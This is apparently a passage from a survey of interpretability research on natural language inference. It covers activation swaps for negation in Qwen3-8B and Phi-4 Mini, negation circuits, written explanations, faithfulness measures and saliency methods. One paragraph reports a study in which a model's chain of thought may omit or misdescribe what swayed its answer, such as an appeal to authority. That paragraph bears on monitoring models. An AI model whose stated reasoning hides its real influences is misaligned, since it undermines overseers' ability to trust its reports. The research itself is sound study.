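### Negation in large language models

One vector holds many kinds of information, so swapping a whole vector is crude. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, swapped only part of the vector in two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. In their inference task, the model labels a hypothesis such as "John visited PlaceA" true, false or unknown, given a premise such as "John did not visit PlaceA". They suspected that models determine two things: whether both sentences describe the same event ($m = 1$ or $0$), and whether both affirm or both deny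 it ($\rho = 1$) or only one denies it ($\rho = -1$). The product $m\rho$ gives the answer: 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown.

They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained a set of 64 directions $B$ for each piece of information. The intervention replaces only the part of a vector that lies along those directions:

$$
\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + BB^\top\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})
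$$

The table shows what percentage of swaps at the last token of the hypothesis produced the predicted answer. Each figure is the lowest from several control conditions, so a failure in one condition is visible even if the average is high.

| Information swapped | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the premise is negated | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| Whether the hypothesis is negated | 77.0 | 88.1 |
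| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Whether the two polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.9 |

A heat map could mark "not" as important here, but it could not show that the model had compared the polarity of two sentences. The last row is not conclusive either, because when the events match, agreement always means true and disagreement always means false, so the directions may represent only the answer. Doan and colleagues checked this by taking the source from a pair with different events. A source with the same polarity relation should have left the answer unchanged, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. They conclude that the directions do not represent agreement independently of whether the events match.

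The same directions, learned only from "did not", also worked for "never", "failed to" and other forms of negation. On 620 MultiNLI examples, selected so that adding a negation to either sentence reverses the label, swapping the polarity relation moved the model's preference between true and false as predicted in 84% to 95% of cases. The hypothesis covers little of ordinary inference because it requires identical events. It gives the wrong answer for "No one visited PlaceA" and does not explain why playing rules out a nap.

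Doan and colleagues measure the difference between the raw scores for true and false, which does not change if both scores rise equally. Taking the gradient of such a difference would have removed the ambiguity in the class score that Ghaeini and colleagues used in 2018.

Few other recent studies of this kind cover natural language inference, but some cover abilities it requires, such as handling negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right completion for 95.2% of ordinary prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones, even though adding the negation moved its scores in the right direction 97.4% of the time. When the researchers stopped the later attention layers from passing information between positions, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. This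 gain is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best starting layer on the same prompts, but it still shows that late attention was promoting words associated with "amphibian", counteracting the effect of "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds that attention heads that support the original answer attend less to it when the prompt contains a negation.

According to *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), models favour one direction when representing the relation between a general word and a specific one. Direction matters for inference because "dog" entails "animal" but not the reverse. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) looks for the parts of a model responsible for syllogistic reasoning.

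Anyone who searches for an "entailment circuit", a small set of components that does the task, will need to check whether the set is specific to entailment and whether it is unique. Li and Subramani found that removing the attention heads and feedforward blocks selected for one task damaged other tasks almost as much. Sets of single neurons were specific, but typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the set shared across the task. A circuit can also be accurate without being the only correct one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that each picked the right name to complete a sentence with 100% accuracy. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96.

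### Explanations in words

A language model can also explain its label in a sentence, such as "A kid cannot play and nap at the same time". People wrote explanations like this for every pair in e-SNLI, and models now produce them on request. These explanations are easier to read than a grid of numbers, but according to Sun's thesis they can be persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

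In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put written explanations into prompts as worked examples, using e-SNLI and five other datasets. They chose examples that the model had got wrong and asked it to explain the correct label instead of its own. On average, these explanations helped later predictions more than explanations of the model's own answers did. An explanation can therefore be useful to a model without describing any decision the model made.

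Dhaini and colleagues also ranked explanations by two published measures of faithfulness. The measures often disagreed substantially, so the choice between them changed which explanations went into the prompt. A single faithfulness score for an explanation of an SNLI label therefore deserves little trust. Selecting the highest-ranked explanations improved performance slightly on average but sometimes made it worse.

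A *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, has a better claim to faithfulness, because the model computes the answer partly from that text. But the text may omit or misdescribe what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines answers that shift in response to an appeal to authority. The written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the appeal, which helps anyone monitoring the model. However, seven kinds of patching test found no compact place inside the model where the appeal took effect, so the researchers could not check whether the reasoning described its influence correctly. The experiment did not involve natural language inference.

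A saliency map estimates which input words affect the model's score, while the sentence about playing and napping gives a reason why contradiction is the right label. A model that reacts to "nap" alone could write the same sentence. Unlike a saliency map, though, the sentence names the relation between the two words, and anyone can test it by changing the premise so that the kid is asleep.

Chains of thought also complicate saliency. If a model writes "the kid cannot do both" before its label, the label may depend mostly on those words, and a saliency map over the whole text could show low scores for the premise and hypothesis. One would then have to trace how those two sentences influenced the reasoning.

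### Older methods in current work

The older methods for highlighting input words are still used, mainly to give a reader or developer a quick indication of which words to look at. Sun describes recent adaptations of these methods for language models that generate several tokens. Attention maps are still easy to produce and similarly suggest where to look inside the model, though Singh cautions that attention patterns do not reliably identify the procedure a model follows.

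Ghaeini and colleagues introduced derivatives with respect to internal quantities to this task for visual inspection, but researchers now use them mostly to choose which components to test. A gradient or relevance score ranks thousands of heads in a few passes, and researchers then remove or swap the highest-ranked ones. Ranking errors matter less in this role because the intervention can expose a component that scored highly for no good reason. However, it cannot recover a component that the ranking missed, and saturation can still cause such misses.

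Gate plots have no counterpart in standard transformers, only in gated models such as Mamba.
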